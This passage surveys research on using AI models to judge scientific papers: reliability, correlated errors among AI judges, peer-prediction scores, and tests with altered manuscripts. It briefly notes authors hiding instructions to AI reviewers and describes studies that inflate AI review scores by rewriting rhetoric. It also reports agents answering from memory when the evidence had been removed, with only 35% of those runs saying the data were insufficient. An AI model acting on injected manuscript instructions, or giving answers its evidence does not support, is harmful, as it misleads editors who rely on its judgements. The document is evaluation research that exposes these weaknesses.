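In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let agents choose their own questions and tried to run every experiment they proposed. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once alone and once as a team of several copies. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, set a numerical threshold for each result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. One model refused one paper when working alone, which left 415 proposals.

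Separate agents attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and 412 produced a result. Three AI auditors and two other AI judges who searched for earlier work then rated 194 experiments (47%) as sound, valuable and new. Reviewers from the same three models as the auditors judged only 73 of those to be both non-obvious and more than a check on, or variation of, the original paper.

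The experiment that an agent ranked first was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent wrote down first did almost as well, trailing by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. Nearly half of all the proposed experiments met that standard, so the agents' choices would have looked better than they were without results for the lower-ranked experiments.

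The test of the forecasts was more independent, because a computer deleted the original results, reran the code on a new machine and compared the number with the threshold. Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails.

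The agents averaged 0.192. Using the pass rate from the other papers as the forecast for every experiment gave 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict the results. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well, so the agents' own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage.

Each agent set its own threshold, so passing it is not the same as confirming the hypothesis. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

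The value ratings came from AI auditors, and there is no independent outcome to check them against. Two of the auditors were also among the six models being tested. The auditors had seen the results and tended to give higher ranks to experiments that had passed. The 38% could therefore partly reflect preferences that the agents and auditors share. Kanke checked the auditors' judgement of soundness by planting defects in copies of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight and flagged none of the originals. Value, like significance, cannot be checked this way.

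### Did it work, and was it worth doing?

Running an experiment can settle whether a method worked under particular conditions, if someone implemented it properly. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result both times. In rTaste, however, the auditors judged 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3% of those implemented by GPT-6.1 Sol. Before concluding that a model was wrong to recommend an idea that failed, the editor should have a second person or agent implement it.

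A successful result does not show that the experiment was worth doing. In most of these studies, people had already decided what counted as success by choosing the benchmark. Pursuing the score alone can make ideas less interesting. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose ideas by rewarding it for measured results. Its ideas improved on average, but the best ones got no better because the model converged on simple ideas.

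Repeating the blood-storage experiment would probably confirm its small effect without making the result any more scientifically significant. The editor can check the model's predictions of what will work against experimental results, but still has to check its significance scores against what experts value and what later researchers find useful.

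## Estimate reliability with no reference at all

Nobody will ever rerun the studies in most of the editor's 1,000 papers, but the editor still has the models' scores. Running a model again on the same papers shows how consistent its scores are. Comparing several models' scores can show how often each model is right, but only under strong assumptions.

### How often a model repeats its own score

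*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study from October 2026. Zongrui Yang and colleagues had models review each of 200 ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026 ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the share was in the low thirties.

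Voss takes this as a sign that AI review does not yet meet the most basic requirement of reliable evaluation. But ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If a model has a 94.5% chance of giving its usual score on each run, all ten runs will match for only 0.945¹⁰, or about 57%, of papers. Scores are surely less stable for some papers than for others, so GPT-6-Sol's average chance of giving its usual score was probably a little below 94.5%. The differences were also small. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

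Other models vary more. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), several models each reviewed ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a single paper's scores ranged from about 0.5 to 1.24 points, depending on the model. At 1.24, two runs on the same paper differ by about 1.4 points on average.

A coarse scale can make any model look consistent. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), twenty models rated papers from 1 to 4, and 473 of their 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3. A model that chose between those two scores at random, with equal probability, would match its previous score half the time and would always be within one point of it. The editor should therefore compare how much scores vary between runs on the same paper with how much they vary between papers.

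### What averaging can and cannot repair

The intraclass correlation makes this comparison. It is the same share of variance that measured the reliability of NIH reviewers, but with repeated runs in place of reviewers. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rate the abstracts of 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions three times each. The intraclass correlation was only 0.417.

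Averaging repeated runs reduces this kind of error. The Spearman–Brown formula, which applies to repeated runs as well as to multiple reviewers, gives a repeatability of 0.59 for the average of two runs and 0.88 for ten. The correlation with any outside measure grows with the square root of repeatability, so averaging two runs should raise it by about 19% over a single run, and averaging ten should raise it by 45%. No number of runs could raise it by more than 55%. In one of Huang and Zhou's tests, a second run raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.396 to 0.460, a 16% increase.

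Running a model more times does not correct scores that are too high. On a varied set of 232 papers, GPT-4o mini's ratings averaged 2.13 points above the reviewers' on a ten-point scale. A cutoff of 6 on its ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6.

An editor who knows roughly what share of papers to reject can correct a constant bias by moving the cutoff. Huang and Zhou tried this on the full set of submissions, using the share that reviewers had scored below 6. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.004 to 0.112, which is still low because the model did not rank the papers well. Moving the cutoff also can't correct a bias that differs between papers, such as extra points for length.

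AI models that rate papers consistently can still disagree widely with each other about the same papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on 150 papers. The two most consistent changed their rating in only 5% to 6% of repeat runs, but one gave an average rating of 8.43 and the other 4.29. At least one of these averages must be far from the right level, and more repeat runs would not show which.

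The same thing happens outside peer review. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten university exams twice, a week apart. The two sets of totals had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, but both were more generous than a human grader's.

The bias can also change when a company updates its model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, the share of papers that a model recommended accepting fell by more than 50 percentage points between versions. An editor who had set a cutoff for the old version would need a new one.

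### A reliability coefficient that a perfect judge would share

Some researchers assess AI judges with statistics designed for school and psychological tests. These statistics need only one run of the judge and no correct answers, so they would appeal to an editor whose model answers a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions about each paper's soundness.

The Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20) measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the papers. It is roughly what the Spearman–Brown formula gives with checklist items in place of reviewers, so it is low when the items barely correlate with one another.

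Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether KR-20 provides any information about the judge. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, each containing a known subset of ten claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answers for the claims, and Zhu analysed the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts. The model was wrong in 4.72% of its verdicts. KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

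So a judge that never made a mistake would have had the same "reliability" of 0.52. The coefficient was low because each answer contained a random selection of claims, so the presence of one claim was little help in predicting the presence of another. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality. NIH reviewers looked unreliable for a similar reason when they had to rank only good applications.

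The coefficient also doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent claims but rejected only 0.1% of present ones, so it was much too lenient. Zhu could calculate these rates only because the correct verdicts were available. Without them, one has to vary the judge, for example by rewording its instructions or using several judges.

### How three judges can reveal one another's accuracy

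In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often clinicians err when several assess the same patients and nobody knows the right answers. The method first guesses each answer, for example by taking the majority view, and uses the guesses to estimate each clinician's error rates. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the clinicians who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It is called a latent-class method because each patient's true category is hidden.

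In the simplest case, which can be worked out by hand, three judges label each paper +1 if they consider it important and −1 if they don't. Half of the papers really are important, and each judge is as likely to miss an important paper as to overrate an unimportant one. The judges err independently, so one judge's mistake on a paper doesn't change the chance that another judge gets it wrong.

For each pair of judges, the editor multiplies their labels for each paper and averages the products. The product is +1 when the judges agree and −1 when they disagree, so an average of 0.30 means they agree on 65% of papers and disagree on 35%.

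| Judges | Average product | Papers they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 60% |

Each label equals the truth (+1 or −1) multiplied by +1 if the judge is right or −1 if the judge is wrong. When the editor multiplies two labels, the truth is multiplied by itself, which always gives 1. The product therefore doesn't depend on the truth, so the editor doesn't need to know it.

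What remains depends only on how often the judges are right. Let a₁ be judge 1's accuracy minus its error rate, so that a judge who is right 80% of the time has an a of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Because the judges err independently, the average product for judges 1 and 2 is a₁ × a₂. This gives three equations:

- a₁ × a₂ = 0.30
- a₁ × a₃ = 0.24
- a₂ × a₃ = 0.20

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.30 × 0.24/0.20 = 0.36, so a₁ = 0.6. Then a₂ = 0.30/0.6 = 0.5 and a₃ = 0.24/0.6 = 0.4. Each judge's accuracy is (1 + a)/2, which gives 80% for judge 1, 75% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

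The square root could also be −0.6. The judges would then be right only 20%, 25% and 30% of the time, but their labels would agree just as often, so the editor has to assume that they do better than guessing. With 1,000 papers, the 80% estimate also has a margin of error of about six percentage points from chance alone.

Judges may miss important papers more often than they overrate unimportant ones. Three judges are still just enough in that case. Their labels can form eight patterns, which give seven independent frequencies for estimating seven unknowns: the share of important papers, and each judge's accuracy on important and on unimportant ones.

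Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests can be enough to estimate both tests' error rates if doctors use them on two groups of patients and the disease is more common in one group. The editor could likewise run two models on the submissions to two journals, one of which receives a larger share of important papers. This works only if each model's error rates are the same at both journals, which is doubtful if, for example, one journal's papers are longer or more technical.

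### When judges share their mistakes

Suppose judges 1 and 2 are as accurate as before but make more of their mistakes on the same papers. They are both wrong about 125 of the 1,000 papers, compared with 50 if their errors were independent. They agree on 80% of papers, so their average product rises from 0.30 to 0.60. Judge 3 agrees with each of them as often as before.

The formula now gives a₁² = 0.60 × 0.24/0.20 = 0.72, and judge 1 appears to be 92% accurate, although it has not improved.

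| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 64% |

Judge 3 is the only independent judge left, and its estimated accuracy falls because it disagrees with the other two on the papers they both get wrong. Weighting judges by estimated accuracy would then reduce Judge 3's influence.

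Shared errors can't be detected with three judges, because solving for the three unknowns uses all three equations. A fourth judge would give six products for four unknowns, leaving two equations to check the result. The product for judges 1 and 2 times the product for judges 3 and 4 should then equal the product for 1 and 3 times the product for 2 and 4. If judges 1 and 2 share errors, the two sides will usually differ.

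AI judges share errors. When two models reviewed the same ICLR papers, their scores correlated more strongly than those of two people, but that could have been because both models were right. A test with known errors rules this explanation out. Zubeldia and colleagues inserted astrophysics errors and compared which ones six AI reviewing systems found. Every item was a real error, so if the systems had missed errors independently, the correlations would have been close to zero. They were between 0.2 and 0.54. Two systems with the same detailed prompt correlated at 0.48, even though one used single calls to models and the other was an agent with tools. Some errors may be harder for everyone to find, but that would also break the independence assumption.

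*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of AI reviewers. Up to eight models from different families scored 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did. But the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers', and all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

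Extra models add so little because their errors are correlated. If n judges are equally accurate and their errors correlate at c, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, eight judges are equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Mueller tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None made the models' judgements independent while also improving the panel's scores. Errors were measured against human judgements, though, so some of the shared "errors" may be correct judgements about something the reviewers missed.

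### Reward a report for what it reveals about another

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, is a way to pay people for honest opinions that nobody can verify. It scores each person's report by how well the report predicts what somebody else will report.

Paying referees just for agreeing with each other can reward lying. Suppose referees consider one paper in five important. When one referee finds a paper important, a second referee does so 40% of the time, and when the first does not, the second does so 15% of the time. A referee who finds a paper important has a 40% chance of agreeing with the second referee if they say so, and a 60% chance if they say it is unimportant.

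Peer prediction turns each referee's report into a forecast of what another referee will report. If the first referee reports that the paper is important, the forecast is a 40% chance that the second will too, and if the first reports the opposite, the forecast is 15%. The Brier score can then measure how far the forecast was from the second referee's report, with lower scores being better. A referee who finds the paper important has an expected score of 0.24 for an honest report and 0.30 for a dishonest one, so honesty gives the better expected score, provided that the second referee is honest too.

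Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs Judgments with No Gold Standard*, apply this idea to written reviews. Their measure, GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information), estimates the mutual information between an AI review and a human review of the same paper, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other.

GPT-4o first rewrites both reviews in a standard, summarised form, so that writing style counts for less. Another language model, Llama 3.1, then calculates how probable the text of the human review is, first with the AI review in its prompt and then without it. If x is the AI review and y the human one, the score is

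GEM(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the human review given the AI review, and P(y) is its probability without the AI review. The average over many papers estimates the mutual information.

Suppose the human review of the pancreatic cancer paper is a single sentence about blood storage. Llama might give that sentence a probability of 1 in 1,000 without any AI review, and 1 in 50 when given an AI review with doubts about how the two hospitals handled their samples. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 20, which is about 3.0. If the AI review contained only a request for more experiments, the probability might stay at 1 in 1,000, for a score of zero.

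An AI review could also raise its score just by mentioning that the paper is about cancer, since the human review probably mentions cancer too. A second version, GEM-S, avoids this by including the paper's abstract in both prompts, so that a review gets credit only for what it reveals beyond the abstract.

### Tests with degraded and padded reviews

Xu and colleagues checked whether the measure responds to a review's content and not to its presentation. They first removed or damaged the content of reviews in several ways. GEM and GEM-S were the only measures tested whose scores fell significantly every time.

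They then padded the reviews with the same meaningless sentences, and separately had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 reword them. Each change significantly raised the scores GPT-4o gave when it judged the reviews directly. Only GEM and GEM-S did not increase significantly after the padding or the rewording. Both measures also correlated with people's ratings of reviews about as well as GPT-4o's direct scores did.

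GRE-bench uses these measures to rank language models as reviewers. Xu and colleagues ran it on ICLR 2023 papers and found that larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. They take this as further support for the measures, though larger models may just be better at imitating a typical review.

The benchmark can use new papers and reviews every year, which helps avoid contamination. The 2023 reviews were already public when developers trained many of the models available in 2025, so the first results don't have this protection. Newer reviews have the drawback that AI wrote many of them.

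Xu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a better reviewer gets a higher score. One reviewer counts as better than another if adding noise to the first one's reviews could produce the second one's. With enough papers, the better reviewer's score can be lower only by a small amount, which depends on how accurately Llama estimates the probabilities. The proof also assumes that the two reviews of a paper are independent once the paper is fixed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result requires a strong assumption. The result can't be used to rank two reviewers who notice different problems, since neither one's reviews are a noisy copy of the other's.

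For the same reason, a high GEM score does not mean a review is correct. As with correlation, a model gets no credit for finding the storage problem if the human reviewer missed it. If human reviewers habitually ask for more comparisons with other methods, a model can raise its score by asking for them too, whether or not the paper needs them.

### An error that all the judges share

None of these methods can distinguish the truth from a mistake that every judge makes. Suppose the three judges respond to whether a paper's topic is fashionable instead of whether the paper is important. Half of the papers are on fashionable topics, and 60% of those are important, compared with 40% of the rest. Judges 1, 2 and 3 correctly identify whether a topic is fashionable 80%, 75% and 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

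The average products are again 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, so the formula gives the same accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%. But these figures now measure how accurately the judges recognise fashion. Judge 1 labels 80% of fashionable papers and 20% of unfashionable ones as important, so it is right about importance only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%, of the time. Judges 2 and 3 are right 55% and 54% of the time. A fourth judge that also followed fashion would pass the consistency check.

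The formula measures whatever the judges have in common, and the editor has to show separately that this is importance. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises anyone who uses an AI judge to define the quality they want to measure before choosing the criteria, and to state what the criteria miss.

A few dozen papers with known errors can reveal when agreement among AI judges overstates their ability to detect unsound work. If the agreement method estimates that a model identifies 80% of flawed papers, but the model catches only half of the known errors, then either the judges tend to miss the same errors or the known errors are unusually hard to find. The editor has no comparable set of papers whose significance is certain, so agreement about significance may reflect only a shared bias toward fashionable topics.

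## Check whether irrelevant changes alter the verdict

Nobody knows the correct significance score for the pancreatic cancer paper, but reordering the acknowledgements should not change it. If a model gives one version a 5 and the other a 7, at least one score is wrong by a point or more, because no number is less than a point from both. The editor can therefore find some errors without a reference score, including errors that every available model makes.

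### How to run the test

The editor picks some papers and makes a second version of each that differs in one feature, such as the wording of the abstract. Someone who doesn't know which version is the original confirms that both report the same science. The model then reviews each version at least twice, in separate sessions, because its scores vary even on identical text. For each paper, the editor subtracts the original's average score from the changed version's, then averages these differences across papers.

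Here is a made-up example with five papers.

| Paper | Original, two reviews | Changed version, two reviews | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 3 | 4, 3 | +0.5 |
| Q | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | +1.0 |
| R | 5, 6 | 7, 7 | +1.5 |
| S | 6, 6 | 6, 7 | +0.5 |
| T | 8, 7 | 9, 9 | +1.5 |

The two reviews of the same version differ by a point in four cases out of ten, so paper P's half-point rise could easily be chance. The average rise of 1.0 is more certain. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their average has a standard error of 0.5/√5, or about 0.22, and a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6. If the changed versions had come from five other papers of similarly mixed quality, the standard error would have been about 1.2, and a one-point difference could easily have been chance.

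The test can't show which version's score is closer to the truth. The model may have overrated the changed versions or underrated the originals.

### Statements about AI use

ICLR now requires authors to state how they used AI. In a November 2026 experiment, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* varied only that statement in 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. The stated AI use ranged from none, to help with writing, code or research, to an agent that planned and ran the experiments, to AI doing all the work. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews, two for nearly every version they read.

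The table shows the average ratings out of 10 that reviewers gave without writing a review. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each possible rating, and its row uses the most probable one.

| Reviewer | Rating with "no AI" | Change with "AI agent" | Change with "AI did everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
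| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | −0.13 | −0.45 |

Statements about AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. The statement about an agent significantly lowered the ratings of Jev, Argon and Sonnet, and all six reviewers gave lower ratings when told AI had done everything. Jev's drop of 0.11 was significant while Haiku's drop of 0.13 was not, partly because Jev's ratings are more consistent when repeated. Most of these changes are small compared with the gap of almost 4.5 points between the most generous and strictest reviewers.

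A small average change can still reverse many decisions. The researchers simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers on one AI reviewer's rating, then added a statement disclosing the use of an agent to one accepted paper at a time. When decisions used Jev's most probable rating, the statement raised the share of accepted papers that were then rejected by 13 percentage points, compared with a second review without the statement. When they used Jev's average rating, weighted by its probabilities, the increase was 77 points. The weighted average can take many more values than the six levels on the form, so papers' scores are close together and a drop of 0.44 puts most of the accepted papers below the cutoff. An editor should therefore test the same output that will be used to accept or reject papers.

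The statement of AI use may not be irrelevant, because a reader has some reason to be more careful with experiments that an agent ran. The researchers reply that such a doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the data and code, and that these reviewers lowered the rating without checking either. This reply is stronger for significance than for soundness, because a significance score assumes the results are correct and so should not depend on who ran the experiments. The harshest statement is also a less clean test, because it was the only statement of AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the content.

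The authors' institutions are even less relevant to a paper's science. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites experiments by Howell and colleagues and by Vasu and colleagues in which AI reviewers rated identical manuscripts higher when the authors came from prestigious institutions. Another experiment, by Alharbi, did not find this effect. The editor can avoid both problems by deleting names, affiliations and AI-use statements before giving a paper to the model.

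### The same evidence, presented differently

The editor can't delete the writing, though. In June 2026, Yang, Sha and colleagues tested how much an author could gain by changing only a paper's presentation (*No Hidden Prompts Needed!*). They had a language model revise passages such as the abstract, introduction and discussion in more than 500 unpublished preprints, but did not let it change the experiments, figures, equations or numerical results. An AI reviewer assessed each revision three times, and the system used its comments to plan the next one. This continued for up to eight rounds, and the system kept only revisions that improved the reviews.

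The revised papers' scores rose by 1.21 points out of 10 on average, and by at least one point for 75.1% of papers. Repeated reviews of the same version had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points, depending on the model. Keeping the best of several rounds favours versions that scored well by chance, but this explains little of the gain. Even for the least consistent reviewer, picking the luckiest of eight rounds would raise an average of three reviews by only about 0.23 points. When a model that had not guided the revisions scored some of the revised papers, they still gained 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 when the same model did both.

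The 1.21-point gain is what a determined author could achieve, since the system searched for higher scores. A single rewrite after one round of feedback gained 0.25 to 0.33 points. Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments also levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, so the scores still depended partly on substance.

It is less clear that the scientific content stayed the same, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it did. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and only 20 pairs met the researchers' standard for preserved content. On a scale from 0 to 2, the experimental setup scored 1.93 for preservation, but the main claims scored only 0.97. A paper can become more or less sound when only its claims change, so some of the higher scores may have been deserved, for example if a revision toned down an exaggerated claim.

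One of their cases is hard to explain that way. The reviewer criticised a paper for using only two datasets and scored it 3. The revised paper used the same two datasets, but the reviewer scored it 6 and praised the validation as comprehensive. It still complained about the datasets, but more mildly.

Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which can raise the ratings.

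### Which changes of rhetoric matter

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested different kinds of rewriting separately. It used 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six ranges of human ratings. Two language models rewrote every paper in two opposite directions on each of six features, and five AI reviewers rated the results. The table shows averages across the reviewers, the rewriting models and two review prompts.

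| Feature | First version | Second version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported comparisons (more or less) | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty (assertive or cautious) | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope of the claims (broad or narrow) | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions (listed or woven into the text) | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical language (formal or plain) | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
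| Vocabulary and sentences (complex or simple) | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Most versions had only one review, so an unlucky low score for the original tended to rise after any rewrite, and a lucky high score tended to fall. Writing in both directions avoids this problem, because the gap subtracts one rewrite's change from the other's, which cancels the original score.

The three largest gaps all concern how strongly authors argue for their work, while complex vocabulary made little difference. Emphasising the comparisons more, rather than less, raised the chance of a score of 6 or better by 13 percentage points. Li and colleagues warn that such reviewers may penalise authors who are appropriately cautious. That would be a serious fault in a judge of soundness, because the same evidence more easily supports a narrower claim.

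Telling the reviewers to be stricter didn't help. A second prompt demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told them not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This prompt lowered the average rating by 1.36 points, but the gap for emphasis grew from 0.46 with the ordinary prompt to 0.72. Sensitivity rose for some reviewers and fell for others.

### When good writing is evidence

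Clear writing can justify a higher score. A referee can't check an argument that is too muddled to follow, and researchers who write carefully may also run careful experiments. Most review forms have a presentation score for this reason.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI reviewers apparently took confident wording as a sign of better science. If they had only been giving credit for clarity, their presentation scores should have changed along with their overall ratings, but the two changes were only weakly associated. For most reviewers, changes in the overall rating were more closely associated with changes in the scores for contribution and soundness.

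Polished writing might still help to predict a paper's quality. In a mathematical model of journals, Bichler and Gopal assume that more capable authors produce both better research and better prose. A reviewer who wants only to predict quality therefore has reason to reward polish, even when AI makes it easy. But rewarding polish also draws authors' effort away from research. In the model, as polishing gets easier, a journal gains more by committing to ignore presentation, although it then selects papers less accurately. An editor could reasonably choose either policy, but should know which one the AI reviewer is following.

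Human reviewers respond to presentation too. Bichler and Gopal analysed 150,634 ICLR reviews and compared reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 and 2025, when two reviewers gave a paper the same scores for soundness and contribution, the one who scored its presentation one point higher, on a four-point scale, gave an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is about 0.4 points, similar to the gaps for AI reviewers.

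However, the two measurements aren't equivalent. The human figure is a correlation, which may arise because reviewers who like a paper score everything about it more generously. It also holds soundness and contribution scores fixed, so it leaves out any effect of good writing on those scores, which is where the AI reviewers went wrong. An experiment that Bichler and Gopal cite is closer to a fair comparison. In 2024, Feld and colleagues found that economists rated working papers higher after language editing, though the editing may also have made the contribution easier to see. To find out whether models are more easily swayed than people, researchers would have to give both the same pairs of papers.

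Authors can test dozens of drafts on an AI reviewer before they submit, which they can't do with a human referee. An editor can remove part of this advantage by keeping the choice of model secret, but the revisions in the June experiment kept well over half of their effect when another model scored them.

### Topics can't be swapped

A paper's topic can't be changed, say from nursing to virology, without also changing its science, so Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, looked for patterns in the scores of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. Two models each scored every article five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text.

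When given titles and abstracts, GPT-OSS-120B scored articles about viruses, genes and cells higher than articles about patients, students and surveys. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of articles above the median score and 3.2% of those below it. These patterns might reflect real differences in quality. The most statistically distinctive word was "we", which appeared in 55.5% of articles above the median and 39.1% of those below it. Thelwall notes that first-person writing was also associated with higher scores from the REF's human experts.

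The models also differed from each other. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave relatively higher scores than GPT-OSS-120B to machine learning research. Thelwall concludes that at least one model is biased, which follows if each article has one right score. That assumption is reasonable for soundness, but for significance the models may instead have learned different values. The editor would still have to decide which values to use.

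### Remove the evidence

A model that gave every paper a 7 would pass every test that compares versions of a paper with only irrelevant differences, so the editor also needs to test a change that should alter the verdict, such as deleting the results behind a paper's main claim. Dycke and Gurevych did this by planting faulty reasoning in papers, with harmless edits as a control.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applied this check in October to agents that analyse data. The agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. Zhang and Li edited the data files in three ways. One edit only shuffled and renamed things, another removed the evidence for the right answer, and a third reversed the evidence so that it supported a different answer. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect.

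The agents running Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. Harmless edits changed their answers no more often than a second run did. When the deciding evidence was removed, they still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In one of these runs, an agent noticed that the files no longer contained the gene it needed, then chose that gene anyway as "the only option left". The question format explains some of this score, because an agent can rule out the other options, but only 35% of these runs reported that the data were insufficient to answer the question.

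Zhang and Li then counted how often an agent did three things: gave the right answer, changed that answer or flagged a problem when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The Claude agents did all three only 41% of the time.

Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. On the ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. With the codes, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could analyse the data, but when they saw the real names they often relied on what they already knew. In most of the runs where they kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict with established biology, though such a conflict might also lead a scientist to distrust the data.

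AI judges made the problem worse. When they graded the runs with reversed evidence against the original answer key, they nearly always preferred an agent that ignored the evidence to one that followed it. Telling the judges to grade whether the answer followed from the data mostly corrected this.

These agents were answering questions rather than reviewing papers, but a model reviewing a paper can also rely on memory when a claim is familiar. The editor can check for this by deleting the results from a copy of each test paper and leaving the claims. The soundness score should fall sharply. The significance score should hardly move, because it rates how much the results would matter if they were correct. If neither score falls, the model is probably judging the claims and not the evidence. If both fall, it isn't separating significance from soundness.

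## Tell a weak model from a missing answer

Suppose the model's significance scores correlate at only 0.3 with the average of the referees' scores. The model may be bad at recognising important work, in which case the editor should look for a better one. Or the referees may agree so little about importance that no model could match their average much better. In that case, the editor has to decide what the journal values before any model can help.

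### What each explanation predicts

If the model is weak, skilled people should already outperform it, and a stronger model, more context or better tools should raise the scores. If the answer is missing, scores for both people and models should level off near the agreement ceiling, and which judge looks best should depend on which reference is used.

| Test | If the model is weak | If the answer is missing |
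|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger model, better tools or more context | Scores rise towards the ceiling | Scores have stalled near the ceiling |
| Ask skilled people to judge the same papers | They agree with one another and beat the model | They disagree with one another too |
| Switch to a different reference | The same judge comes out on top | A different judge may come out on top |
| Look at the papers the model gets wrong | People agree about many of them | People disagree about most of them |

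Suppose the ceiling on correlation with the referees' average is 0.74 and the editor tests three generations of a model. Correlations of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 would suggest a weak model that is improving, since the newest has reached only 81% of the ceiling. Correlations of 0.62, 0.66 and 0.67 would suggest a missing answer, because the newest has reached 91% of the ceiling and progress has nearly stopped. If the correlations were 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30, progress would have stopped far below the ceiling, probably because the models lack something that general ability doesn't supply, such as facts the paper leaves out or training in this kind of judgement.

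If people had little time to check a paper, their disagreement is weak evidence of a missing answer. Two referees may disagree about the pancreatic cancer paper only because one of them asked how the hospitals stored the blood. Judgements of soundness therefore need to be compared with those of experts who have had time to check.

### Training without an answer key

A model can also be weak because the answer is missing. Developers improve a model at mathematics and programming by rewarding attempts that a checker accepts. For soundness, they can similarly plant errors in papers and reward the model for finding them. No such check exists for significance, so models may be bad at judging it because developers have not been able to train them to do it.

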